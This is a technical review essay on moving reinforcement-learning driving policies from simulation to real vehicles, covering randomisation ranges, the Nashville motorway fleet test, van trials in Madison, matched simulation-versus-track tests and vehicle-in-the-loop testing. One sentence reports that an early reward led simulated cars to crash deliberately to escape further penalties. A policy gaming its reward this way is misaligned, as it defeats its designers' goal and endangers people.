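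Some claims about weather are based on reasoning instead of tests. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving (2025)* describes a method that keeps a real vehicle aligned with a virtual one, without further training of the RL policy. The paper's conclusion calls robustness to road friction and weather an important implication of the approach, but leaves off-road driving, higher speeds and other harder conditions to future work. The reasoning is plausible when the tyres have enough grip to follow the virtual vehicle, but on ice a real car cannot follow a virtual car that brakes harder than the ice allows.

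### Checking the randomisation ranges

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for a real vehicle only if the ranges include the real values, which researchers can check with field measurements. Lee and Joe varied motor delay between 10 and 40 milliseconds during training, but the delays they measured averaged 40. Unless the simulated motors had additional lag, many of the real delays were longer than any in training. Their range for position noise was too high, since they used 4 to 10 cm in training but measured less than 1 cm on the stationary receiver.

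Tóth and colleagues' upper limit for μ was slightly too low for their own test track. Wiberg and colleagues took their delay ranges from measurements on the machine. They conclude that training with these delays helped the transfer to reality more than anything else except the actuator model.

Measuring friction can be simple. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform (2026)* used a force gauge to find the sideways grip of a small racing car. Skipping the measurement and making every range very wide is risky because domain randomisation can produce overly cautious policies, according to the same paper, which avoids the problem by training only on the real car. *ReBound (2026)* describes several projects that let small cars learn in the real world because transferring a policy from simulation is difficult. Training on real cars removes the simulator's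 errors but greatly reduces the number of conditions a policy can practise in.

Zhao and colleagues tested how far the friction coefficient (μ) used in training could be from the real value before the controller failed. They couldn't change their test surface, where μ was between about 0.8 and 0.9, so they varied μ in the training simulator. The combined controller completed both the U-turn and the right-angle turn on the real car after training at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, although the U-turn took 7.24 seconds after training at 0.65, compared with 4.81 seconds at the best value. After training at 0.55, it failed both turns, completing 127 degrees of the U-turn and 53 degrees of the right-angle turn.

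Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of grip on the real road. That doesn't fit the U-turn, where the real surface apparently had more grip than the simulated one. More likely, the rear tyres didn't slide as readily as they had in simulation. The experiment also provides little evidence about training a policy with much more grip than the road has, which is the more dangerous mistake for ordinary driving, because the highest friction value used in training, 0.95, was only slightly above the real friction.

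### Few runs, low speeds and no other vehicles

The six experiments below have very different vehicles and surfaces but share several limits.

| Experiment | Vehicle | Speed | Surface | Compared with | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Joe | 30 kg robot | 2 km/h | Flat and sloping grass | Pure Pursuit | Number not given |
| Wiberg and colleagues | 17-tonne forestry machine | About 3 km/h | Level gravel, ramp, bumps | Other RL policies, a human driver on the ramp | One drive per policy to each of three targets, plus obstacle tests |
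| Nagariya and colleagues | 280 kg and 1,590 kg off-road vehicles | 14 km/h | Grass, mud, gravel, dust | A model-based controller | Results for two paths per vehicle |
| Dai and Zhou (not RL) | 1,300 kg vehicle | 20 km/h | Normal, muddy and snowy road | No other controller on the road | Number not given |
| Tóth and colleagues | Sports car | 36 km/h | Dry asphalt | Simulation | One 10-second run plotted |
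| Zhao and colleagues | Full-size electric car | Up to 46 km/h | Dry and wet road | RL and predictive controllers separately | One result per controller and bend |

One successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the calculation behind the 3/n rule. Even that assumes the run is a fair sample, and developers often keep adjusting a system until it works. Tóth and colleagues, for example, kept testing on the car and improving their simulator until the policy could drift. This is sensible engineering, but the final run shows only that the policy can drift and doesn't measure how often it will. Field tests are more informative when they reveal a mechanism, such as the engine lag or the struggling hydraulics, because a single clear observation can show that a simulator is missing something.

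More runs are hard to get because tyres wear out, surfaces change, and bad weather can prevent testing. Wiberg and colleagues wanted to test a forestry machine on natural forest terrain, but the ground was too wet that November to transport it there. They tested it on a car park instead, and they caution that natural terrain may magnify the effects of their simplified tyre model.

Late braking can also go unnoticed at low speeds. On a 10-degree descent with μ = 0.35, Lee and Joe's robot could stop from 0.6 m/s in about 11 cm, while a car at 50 km/h would need about 57 m. None of the six experiments reached 50 km/h, and the RL policy with the highest speed in the table ran into the edge of the track.

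None of the vehicles had to respond to another vehicle either. This is reasonable for a path tracker, but several of these projects have broader aims. Zhao and colleagues say they aim to deploy an RL controller in "a real traffic environment", yet their policy's inputs cover only the car's own motion and the shape of the track. The forestry machine's height map could in principle show an obstacle, but it came from an aerial scan made two years before the tests, so it would not include a recently parked car.

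Tóth and colleagues propose drifting as a way to avoid collisions, but a drifting car takes up more of the road. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide needs a strip about 3.1 m wide when it slides at 19 degrees, and about 4.8 m wide at the 63 degrees that Djeumou and colleagues reached. The extra width is harmless on an empty proving ground, but a 63-degree slide in a 3.5 m lane would put part of the car into the next lane, where there may be traffic.

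## Road tests among other vehicles

Early RL policies on real cars mainly had to follow the road. In 2018, Kendall and colleagues trained theirs directly in a car on a short private road. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński and colleagues instead trained a policy in CARLA, then used it to steer a full-size car from camera images. Researchers have since tested learned policies around other road users, on a motorway at rush hour and on city streets at low speed.

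### A hundred cars in Nashville's rush hour

In November 2022, 100 Nissan Rogues joined the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. An RL policy adjusted each car's cruise control while a human driver steered. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes it as the largest test up to 2023 of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. When one driver brakes in dense traffic, the next often brakes a little harder, until cars farther back stop for no visible reason. A car that keeps a larger gap and slows gently can absorb part of this stop-and-go wave and save fuel for the cars behind it.

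The team trained the policy in a one-lane simulator built from recordings. Researchers had driven an instrumented car along 14.5 km of the same motorway and recorded its speed and distance from the car in front. In the simulator, the first car repeats one of these drives, the RL car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the RL car. These drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that make small disturbances grow into waves. The first car doesn't react to the others, but this matters less than in most log replay because drivers seldom respond to the car behind them.

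The first reward penalised only fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash to avoid further penalties. The crashes stopped in the third version, when the team added the fuel use of the cars behind to the reward and made the policy plan over a longer period.

Training included no lane changes. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues tested how much this mattered for a related controller, which sets the car's acceleration directly. They let simulated cars cut in or leave the lane, with probabilities fitted to data from Interstate 24. With RL controlling 4% of the cars, the gain in miles per gallon fell from 20% to 15% on the recording with the most room for improvement and from 17% to 8% on another, but rose slightly on two others. The controller could still save fuel when other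 cars cut in. However, the simulator adjusted the position of each new car to leave a safe gap, so these runs did not test dangerous cut-ins.

### What surrounded the policy

Lichtlé and colleagues put a hard-coded failsafe around their acceleration controller. It brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the gap to the car in front falls to

6 × (1.133v + 1 − u)

where v is the speed of the RL car and u the speed of the car in front, both in metres per second. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the failsafe acts at 30 m, or one second of driving. If the car in front is stationary, it acts at 210 m. Another rule makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds 120 m or six seconds of driving, whichever is longer.

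The policy on the 100 cars had much less control. It chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), and the Rogue's factory-fitted cruise control did the accelerating and braking. The policy received a signal that there was a car in front within about 80 m, but not the distance to it. Limits kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's recent speed.

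This was a sensible way to put an experimental policy into rush-hour traffic, because even the shortest gap it could choose was one that any Rogue owner could select. But the test therefore provides little evidence about how safely the policy would drive without the factory system.

### What the road test measured

The team simulated traffic in which 4% of the cars used the final RL controller. Based on the resulting miles-per-gallon figures, traffic would use about 3% less fuel per mile at a bottleneck and 17% to 23% less in a stop-and-go wave, with no saving in free-flowing traffic. In a separate simulation based on a congested drive, fuel economy improved by 9.1%.

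Cameras at 276 points covered 4.2 miles of the motorway, and software reconstructed about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. To estimate the fuel saving, Jang and colleagues compared vehicles close behind an RL car with vehicles further back. They could not measure the saving directly because they didn't know how the same traffic would have moved without the test cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day to compare different days.

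Vehicles closer to an RL car drove more slowly, varied less in speed and, according to a fuel model, burned less fuel per unit of time. In slower traffic during one hour on the Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 m of an RL car than 300 to 600 m behind one.

These results are consistent with the policy smoothing the traffic, but other explanations are possible. Cars bunch together in congestion, so a slow car is more likely to be near an RL car whatever the policy does. A slower car may also burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. Jang and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and the road data neither confirm nor rule out the savings the simulations predicted.

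Several problems on the road had little to do with how the simulated cars moved. The policy received target speeds from a central server, which went offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on the Thursday. More runs in the one-lane simulator would not have revealed these server problems. The controller was meant to operate only on the westbound side, but the software sometimes mistook eastbound cars for westbound ones. On the Monday, when only five cars ran the policy, the team found a delay in the cruise control's response and a fault that set the speed to 59 mph when a car was stopped.

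The share of RL cars also differed from the simulations, where it was 4%. In the road test, about 1% of the week's position records came from test cars, although the share was higher at the busiest times.

### Smoother traffic and safer traffic

Smoother traffic may well be safer. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after speed limits that change with traffic were introduced. But Jang and colleagues report speeds and fuel use, not the number of collisions, near misses or driver takeovers.

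Even a complete crash record from the test would be weak evidence about the policy's safety. Suppose all 100 cars had driven at 60 mph from 6:30 to 9:30 on each of the three mornings when the fleet used the policy. They would have covered 54,000 miles. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, American drivers would have had about 0.1 reported crashes over that distance. A week without a crash would therefore be likely even if the policy made the cars several times as dangerous as ordinary ones.

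The test also produced no results for the main fleet in bad weather, which kept it off the road on the Tuesday. The schedule for that day lists only eight cars, running an experimental version. Jang and colleagues use the day as a comparison without RL cars, but they caution that the weather may have affected the traffic.

### From a simulated town to a real van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used DriveVLM-RL, the policy tested earlier in denser simulated traffic, to drive a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. They did not train the policy on any real driving. A vision-language model, which relates images to written descriptions, helped calculate the reward during training but was not used to drive the van.

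In CARLA, the original policy received an exact overhead map of its surroundings, but the van had to build its own map from one forward-facing camera. A neural network first labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian or another category. A geometric calculation then projects the labels onto the ground to produce a grid in the same format as CARLA's map.

The resulting map is crude. When Huang and colleagues compared it with the exact version in CARLA, it marked 51% of the area as road instead of 31%. Vehicles and pedestrians were so far out of place that their outlines hardly overlapped with the correct ones. The policy could still use the map because the second stage of its training, a third of the total, used these imperfect maps instead of the exact ones.

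The projection also assumes that the ground is flat. The camera was 1.7 m above the road and pointed straight ahead. If the road ahead climbs 5% more steeply than the road under the van, an object on the ground 10 m away appears higher in the image than it would on flat ground, and the calculation places it about 14 m away. Beyond a crest, the calculation places objects too close, which is safer but could cause needless braking.

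Different vehicles also respond differently to the same steering command. Huang and colleagues therefore had the policy choose a speed and a path curvature κ (one divided by the radius of the bend) instead of pedal and steering positions. The van's software converts the curvature into a front-wheel angle

δ = arctan(Lκ)

where L is the distance between the axles. For a bend with a radius of 20 m, the simulated car, with L = 2.875 m, needs an angle of about 8.2 degrees, and the van, with L = 3.67 m, needs about 10.4 degrees. A separate controller adjusts the throttle and brakes to reach the chosen speed. Calibrating all this for the van took about half an hour. The conversion uses the kinematic single-track model, so it corrects for the van's length but not for a slippery road.

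### Sixty trials on one winter day

On 23 December 2025, Huang and colleagues ran three scenarios on two streets. The van had to follow a car whose speed varied, steer around a stationary obstacle, and respond correctly to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crossing. They also tested VLM-RL, a policy trained with a simpler reward, on the same van with the same software.

| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
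|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Stop sign | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of 20 trials with DriveVLM-RL and 16 of 20 with VLM-RL. With so few trials, the true intervention rate for DriveVLM-RL could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, but the difference between 4 and 16 interventions is far too large to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the rewards. However, they tested only one trained version of each policy, and another training run with the same reward might have produced a policy that drove better or worse.

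In simulation, DriveVLM-RL completed only 27% of its routes with the camera-based map. The better road results in the table do not show that it drives better in reality, because the road trials were easier. They isolated one task at a time at no more than 15 km/h, while the simulated routes had traffic lights and 80 other road users, including motorcycles that cut in. In simulated towns where the policy had not trained, its success rate was 10% or less. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the road results as a proof of concept, not as evidence that the policy can drive in unfamiliar places.

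They also prove a lower limit on the policy's total reward on the real vehicle, which they call a transfer guarantee. Like the simulation lemma, it gives little assurance in practice. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, one term subtracts 2d/(1 − γ)² from the simulated total, where d is the total variation between the simulated and real maps that the policy receives. With their γ of 0.98, that term alone is 50, the highest possible total reward, when d is 0.01.

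The paper mentions winter conditions but gives no measurement of the road's friction. Friction would hardly have mattered at 15 km/h, because the van could stop in about 4.4 m even with a coefficient of 0.2. At 50 km/h in rain, a vehicle needs about 25 m to stop, but the policy's map extends only about 20 m ahead.

### Crediting the policy or its safeguards

In both tests, automatic safeguards or a human driver could prevent a crash, so a crash-free record reflects the performance of the policy, safeguards and driver together.

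If the policy creates a dangerous situation in a fraction p of its encounters with other road users, and the safeguards fail to deal with a fraction s of those situations, the vehicle crashes in a fraction ps of encounters. If p is 20% and s is 1%, it crashes in one of every 500 encounters on average, and a test of 20 encounters would have no crashes about 96% of the time. Without the safeguards, it would crash in one of every five encounters.

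Huang and colleagues counted the driver's interventions, which helps to estimate p and is more useful than reporting only that the van hit nothing. But this count excludes the automatic safeguards. The van's software limited its speed, and the published procedure includes full emergency braking if an obstacle comes within a set distance. A trial could count as a success even if the automatic brake stopped the van, as long as no person intervened. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the automatic safeguards acted.

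Before the road trials, Huang and colleagues ran recordings from the van's camera through the policy without letting it drive. When the system detected a hazard in the stop-sign recording, the policy lowered its requested speed from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h, which is still twice the speed limit in the van's software. They treat this only as a check that the policy reacts, since recorded images cannot show how it would have continued to brake as the van slowed down. Even so, the result is a reason to record what the policy requested separately from what the van did.

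In the comparison with VLM-RL, both policies had the same safeguards, so the safeguards alone cannot explain why one succeeded 15 times at the stop sign and the other twice. The driver's judgement might explain some of the difference, because a driver who expects a policy to fail may take over sooner. Not telling the driver which policy is running would reduce that risk.

The following records would separate the contributions more fully.

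| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The policy's command and the command the vehicle carried out, at every step | How often a safeguard changed the command, and by how much |
| The cause of each change (driver, automatic braking, speed limit or cruise control) | Which safeguard the policy depends on |
| The number of encounters that required a response | Whether a low intervention count reflects good driving or easy traffic |
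| A simulation of what would have happened without each takeover | Which takeovers prevented a crash and which were only cautious |
| The same trials with a simple controller and the same safeguards | How well the safeguards perform without the learned policy |

The Nashville team already had most of what it needed for the comparison in the last row. More than 80 Rogues drove with ordinary cruise control on the Monday, and 100 drove with the RL policy adjusting it on the Friday. Counts of hard braking and driver takeovers on both days would have helped show whether the policy made driving more or less hazardous, although differences in traffic would have made the result less certain.

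One example of such a record comes from the same motorway, Interstate 24, where RL policies have set the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles since March 2024. A bad decision has less immediate consequences because the policies control signs rather than vehicles. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a traffic simulator and added rules that override it, for example if a posted limit would differ too much from the traffic speed. They report that up to 98% of decisions needed no override.

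This figure is far more informative about the policy than a crash count for the motorway would be. But the system made about 10 million decisions in its first weeks, so even at 98% the rules would have changed about 200,000 of them. If those were the decisions that mattered most for safety, much of the system's safety would be due to the rules. The software also removes some forbidden choices before the policy selects a speed limit, and these apparently don't count as overrides.

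### When the safeguard needs grip too

Neither vehicle test combined traffic with a road known to be slippery, though researchers do combine the two in simulation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), for example, describes a car-following task in which an RL car drives among human-driven vehicles and tyre friction is one of the variable settings. The same experiment on a real motorway would put other drivers at risk.

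The missing combination matters for the safeguards as well as the policy, because both rely on the same tyres to brake. The failsafe that Lichtlé and colleagues describe starts braking 210 m from a stationary car when the RL car is travelling at 108 km/h. At 3 m/s², the RL car stops in 150 m, with 60 m to spare. If the friction coefficient is 0.2, the tyres can provide less than 2 m/s² of deceleration on a level road, and the RL car hits the stationary one at about 31 km/h. On a 10% descent with the same friction, it hits at about 80 km/h.

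## The same tests run in simulation and on real vehicles

DriveVLM-RL's simulated routes and road trials were too different to show whether the simulator was accurate. In a matched test, engineers instead choose scenarios in simulation, repeat them with a real vehicle, and count how often the two verdicts agree. Only this kind of test directly measures how far a simulated verdict of "safe" can be trusted.

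Few studies publish such counts. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass-or-fail results or how often a driver took over. Far more compared images, speeds or paths.

### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and real

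*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) provides an early model for such tests. They wrote their scenario in Scenic, a programming language that describes traffic situations with ranges instead of fixed values. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The tests vary how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds).

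A second program drew random values from these ranges and ran 1,294 versions in a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of runs.

Fremont and colleagues chose seven versions to repeat at the real site. Two were unsafe in simulation, two were safe and surrounded by other safe versions, and three were safe but close to unsafe ones. The vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with neural networks but isn't an RL policy. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

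| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs (false "unsafe") |
| Safe in simulation | 1 run (false "safe") | 14 runs |

Of the runs that simulation predicted to be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of those it predicted to be safe, 93.3% were safe. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91% for the first group and from 68% to almost 100% for the second.

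These are counts of runs, not scenarios, and the same scenario often gave different results on the track. One of the two unsafe versions was unsafe in two of its four runs, so a team that ran it only once would have had an even chance of dismissing a real danger as a false alarm. Even a perfect simulator cannot always match the result of a single track run of such a scenario.

### Why a false "safe" is worse

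If a simulation wrongly rates a policy unsafe, a track test will usually expose the error. But engineers have no reason to run that test when the simulation wrongly rates a policy safe, so the failure may first appear on a public road.

There can also be more false "safe" verdicts than the table suggests, because Fremont and colleagues chose many unsafe scenarios. In the full simulation, only about 20 in every 1,000 were unsafe. If the table's rates applied to all 1,000, the 20 unsafe scenarios would produce 12 or 13 unsafe runs on the track, and the 980 "safe" ones would produce about 65.

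This probably exaggerates the problem, since 10 of the 15 runs in the "safe" row came from scenarios chosen for being close to failures. But even if only 1% of the 980 were unsafe in reality, they would add about ten unsafe runs, half as many as the 20 scenarios the simulator flagged.

Only one scenario was wrongly predicted to be safe. The car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. The simulated distance alone made this hard to foresee, because it was larger than in one of the two scenarios chosen as clearly safe. Fremont and colleagues had classed this scenario as marginal because similar ones failed, and that was a better warning than the distance.

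### Why the verdicts disagreed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of disagreement between the simulated and real tests. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position, and a person had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the driving software ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

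To reduce the effect of the dummy's timing, the researchers put the timing recorded on the track into the simulator and ran each test five more times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model the effect of driving up a slight slope on the mostly flat test site. The five repeats also differed from one another, although the simulator itself was deterministic, so some of the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

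The researchers also examined why the car behaved unsafely in six track runs. In four, they blamed the planner, which typically alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The only collision happened after the perception software failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second.

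### High agreement from easy scenarios

A single agreement rate can hide the most important errors. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one and found that they agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. In most of the scenarios where they agreed, neither simulator found a failure. Both found a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and most disagreements were failures that the simple simulator missed.

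It is therefore more useful to report separately how many predicted failures are real and how many real failures the simulator predicts. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, did this for a small rover that a neural network steers by camera. They disturbed parts of the camera image and tested a selection of the disturbances on the real rover. About 95% of the failures predicted in simulation also occurred in reality, so a failure in this simulator was strong evidence of a real problem. A pass was much weaker evidence of safety, because the simulator missed a third of the real failures.

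Comparing simulated and real runs can also help engineers improve the simulator. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment with nine navigation models on a small indoor robot. At first, the models' simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

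Some defects are visible only when simulated and real runs are compared. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested a controller that spins a car around. The real car turned through the same angle as the simulated one, but its rotation peaked at 40 degrees per second, compared with 208 in simulation. The simulated car was driving only about 2.3 times as fast, so speed alone does not explain the fivefold difference in rotation rate. The comparison also showed that the simulation's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll contradicted each other, since a real car leans more when it accelerates harder sideways.

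Engineers can also use matched runs to correct a simulated failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated scenarios, and engineers repeat 200 of them, chosen at random, on a track. The real car fails in 6% of the 200, while the simulated car failed in 3%. The simulator's rate is therefore about three percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 5%. The 6% track rate alone would be a little too high, because these 200 scenarios happened to be harder than average.

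*Physical AI* (2026) describes this method in robotics, where it needs 20% to 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone to reach a similarly precise estimate. The paper also notes that the method gives a valid confidence interval for real performance, which simulated success rates alone cannot provide. The method would not work with the seven GoMentum scenarios because Fremont and colleagues did not choose them at random.

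### Four levels from simulation to reality

A matched test shows that a simulator is wrong, but not which part causes the error. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) investigated this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* by replacing simulated parts with real ones in steps. They used a small model car on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles.

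At the first level, everything is simulated. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves but receives only simulated sensor data. In a mixed-reality test, the simulator adds virtual obstacles to the real car's camera images and depth measurements. At the last level, the car and the obstacles are both real.

The tests covered two driving systems, neither trained by RL. The camera system is a neural network that learned to steer around obstacles by copying recorded laps. The depth system detects obstacles with a laser-like depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it. Both systems completed every run on an easy course at all four levels, so the easy course could not reveal any difference between the levels. The table shows how many runs in the harder tests ended in a collision or off the track.

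| Level | Camera system, hard course | Depth system, hard course | Camera system, unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Real driving | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

In pure simulation, the camera system failed on a course that the real car always completed, but it succeeded in a room where the real car always failed.

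In pure simulation, the car travelled 30% too far for the same throttle commands, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Both errors almost disappeared in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, as expected, because those tests move the same car as the real-world tests. Braking distance, however, was less accurate with the vehicle in the loop than in pure simulation. The real car normally stopped in 18 cm, but the distance was 5 cm longer in the vehicle-in-the-loop test and 2 cm shorter in pure simulation.

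More realistic movement did not correct the test result for the camera system, because its images were still simulated. On a scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The cars' paths were also closest to those in real driving when tested in mixed reality. On the hard course, the camera system's path differed from the real one by 3.25 m in simulation, 3.55 m with the vehicle in the loop and 0.30 m in mixed reality.

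The depth system's failures also came from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the exact obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality.

The number of runs is small. If the depth system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, all four failures would still occur in the real runs about 4% of the time. The difference between two and four failures in eight runs could easily be due to chance. The finding that perception mattered more than movement comes from a slow car on an indoor floor, and the tyres could matter much more on a wet hill.

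### A real skid towards a virtual car

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is well suited to slippery surfaces with another vehicle ahead, a combination missing from the road tests. The real car can skid on a wet slope while the car it must avoid is simulated.

1. The simulator places a copy of the real car on a virtual road, with a stopped car ahead.
2. It calculates what the real car's sensors would detect and sends this to the policy.
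3. The policy chooses a steering and braking command, which the real car carries out.
4. Tracking equipment measures how the real car moves on the real surface.
5. The simulator moves its copy to the measured position, and the loop starts again.

In the model-car experiment, this loop ran about 20 times a second.

Suppose the real car repeats the earlier braking example on a wet 10% slope, travelling at 50 km/h with the virtual car 20 m ahead. The simulator records a collision at about 31 km/h, while the real car slides another 13 m over empty road. The tyres are on the actual surface, so the simulator doesn't have to model their behaviour. The test needs a safety driver and enough clear space beyond the virtual car, but it doesn't endanger a second vehicle.

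The timing must be accurate, because if the simulator's copy lags 50 milliseconds behind the real car at 50 km/h, the virtual car appears about 70 cm too far away and the policy may brake too late. The surface is also hard to reproduce. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that environmental conditions on a proving ground cannot be replicated, so two runs on the same wet slope may have different grip. Engineers would need to measure friction before each run and repeat the test.

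Researchers have used the method for ordinary traffic situations. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025), a real car stopped for a virtual one, drove on once that car had gone, and kept its distance from a virtual car ahead. The size of the laboratory limited the traffic, and the system could not test controllers that rely on cameras.

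People can also control some of the other road users. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) combines simulated traffic with vehicles that people control remotely, and *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) connects a real car on a test bench to a bicycle simulator with a human rider.

### Moving a policy from simulation to the car in stages

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is often the last of several stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa et al., 2022) describes such a process for an RL policy that steers a small electric car along a path.

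Voogd and colleagues first tested the policy with a digital twin of the car. They then ran it on the vehicle's own type of control computer in a hardware-in-the-loop test. This stage matters because a neural network can change when engineers convert it for a vehicle. A participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reported that models may behave differently after conversion and optimisation. Finally, Voogd and colleagues put the policy on the real car in a closed car park in Leuven, Belgium.

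The tests compared three policies, one trained with the simple single-track model and two with the digital twin. The simple-model policy and one of the digital-twin policies also trained on paths recorded from real driving.

| Training | Average path error in simulation | Average path error on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track model, recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Digital twin, recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
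| Digital twin, virtual paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

The policy with the smallest error in simulation came second on the car, so the simulated ranking was wrong, as it was for the forestry machine. The simulator's level of detail does not explain this, because Voogd and colleagues tested all three policies in the digital twin, including the one trained with the simpler model.

The averages cover eight paths in simulation but only four on the car, or three for the simple-model policy, so they are not perfectly matched. The results for individual paths support the same conclusion. The simple-model policy's error was 1.55 to 4.75 times as large on the car as in simulation, compared with 1.05 to 1.6 times for the digital-twin policy with recorded paths. However, the more realistic digital twin took almost 12 hours to simulate 100,000 steps, while the single-track model took about 42 minutes.

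The real car's steering wheel also locked at random in several trials, a fault that the simulation apparently lacked, but the policy usually recovered. Voogd and colleagues call the control performance "satisfactory and safe", although the policy's inputs describe only the path and the car's own motion. Their final stage used a real vehicle but no virtual traffic that the policy could respond to. It therefore supports a claim about path tracking in a car park, but not about avoiding other cars.

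*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* runs the virtual and real cars at the same time. The policy drives a virtual car with single-track dynamics, and conventional controllers make the real car follow about a tenth of a second behind. The virtual car pauses if the real car falls too far back and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

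The real car drove a 1.9 km route through a paved, closed test area at up to 40 km/h. It was on average 2.9 cm to the side of the virtual car's path. Its error along the path averaged 6.8 cm and reached 50 cm at most. These figures measure how closely the real car copied the virtual one. The researchers did not analyse how well the policy itself drove.

The virtual car can brake at no more than 2 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.2 on a level road. The real car might match that braking in rain, at least in a straight line. From 40 km/h, the virtual car would stop in about 31 m, but the real one would need about 63 m on ice with a coefficient of 0.1.

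### What remains untested

A virtual car does not reflect real radar waves or laser pulses. If the simulator gives the policy the virtual car's exact position, the test can show whether the test vehicle stops in time, but not whether it would detect a real car. The one collision at GoMentum followed a detection failure, which a vehicle-in-the-loop test with perfect detection would probably have missed.

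Mixed reality covers more of the sensor problem, but the virtual object is still drawn onto real data. The model-car system places virtual objects over the camera image, so a car beyond a crest could show through the hill unless the simulator also contained the hill. The simulator also has to imitate the spray that real vehicles throw up and the reflections from their wet paint and lights. Engineers can check some of this separately by placing a real parked car or a soft dummy car on the wet surface and recording what the sensors detect as the test vehicle approaches slowly.

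The behaviour of virtual traffic also needs checking. A stopped car is easy to simulate, but for a virtual car braking on the same wet hill as the real vehicle, both the tyres' grip and the driver's reactions have to be modelled. A modelling mistake could make the test too easy even though the vehicle under test is real.

Some developers are still working out how to measure how closely a test that combines real vehicles with simulation matches reality. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports a demonstration that linked three real vehicles on a test track to a simulation, but its quantitative results came from simulation, and a numerical measure of the gap between the test and reality was still in development.

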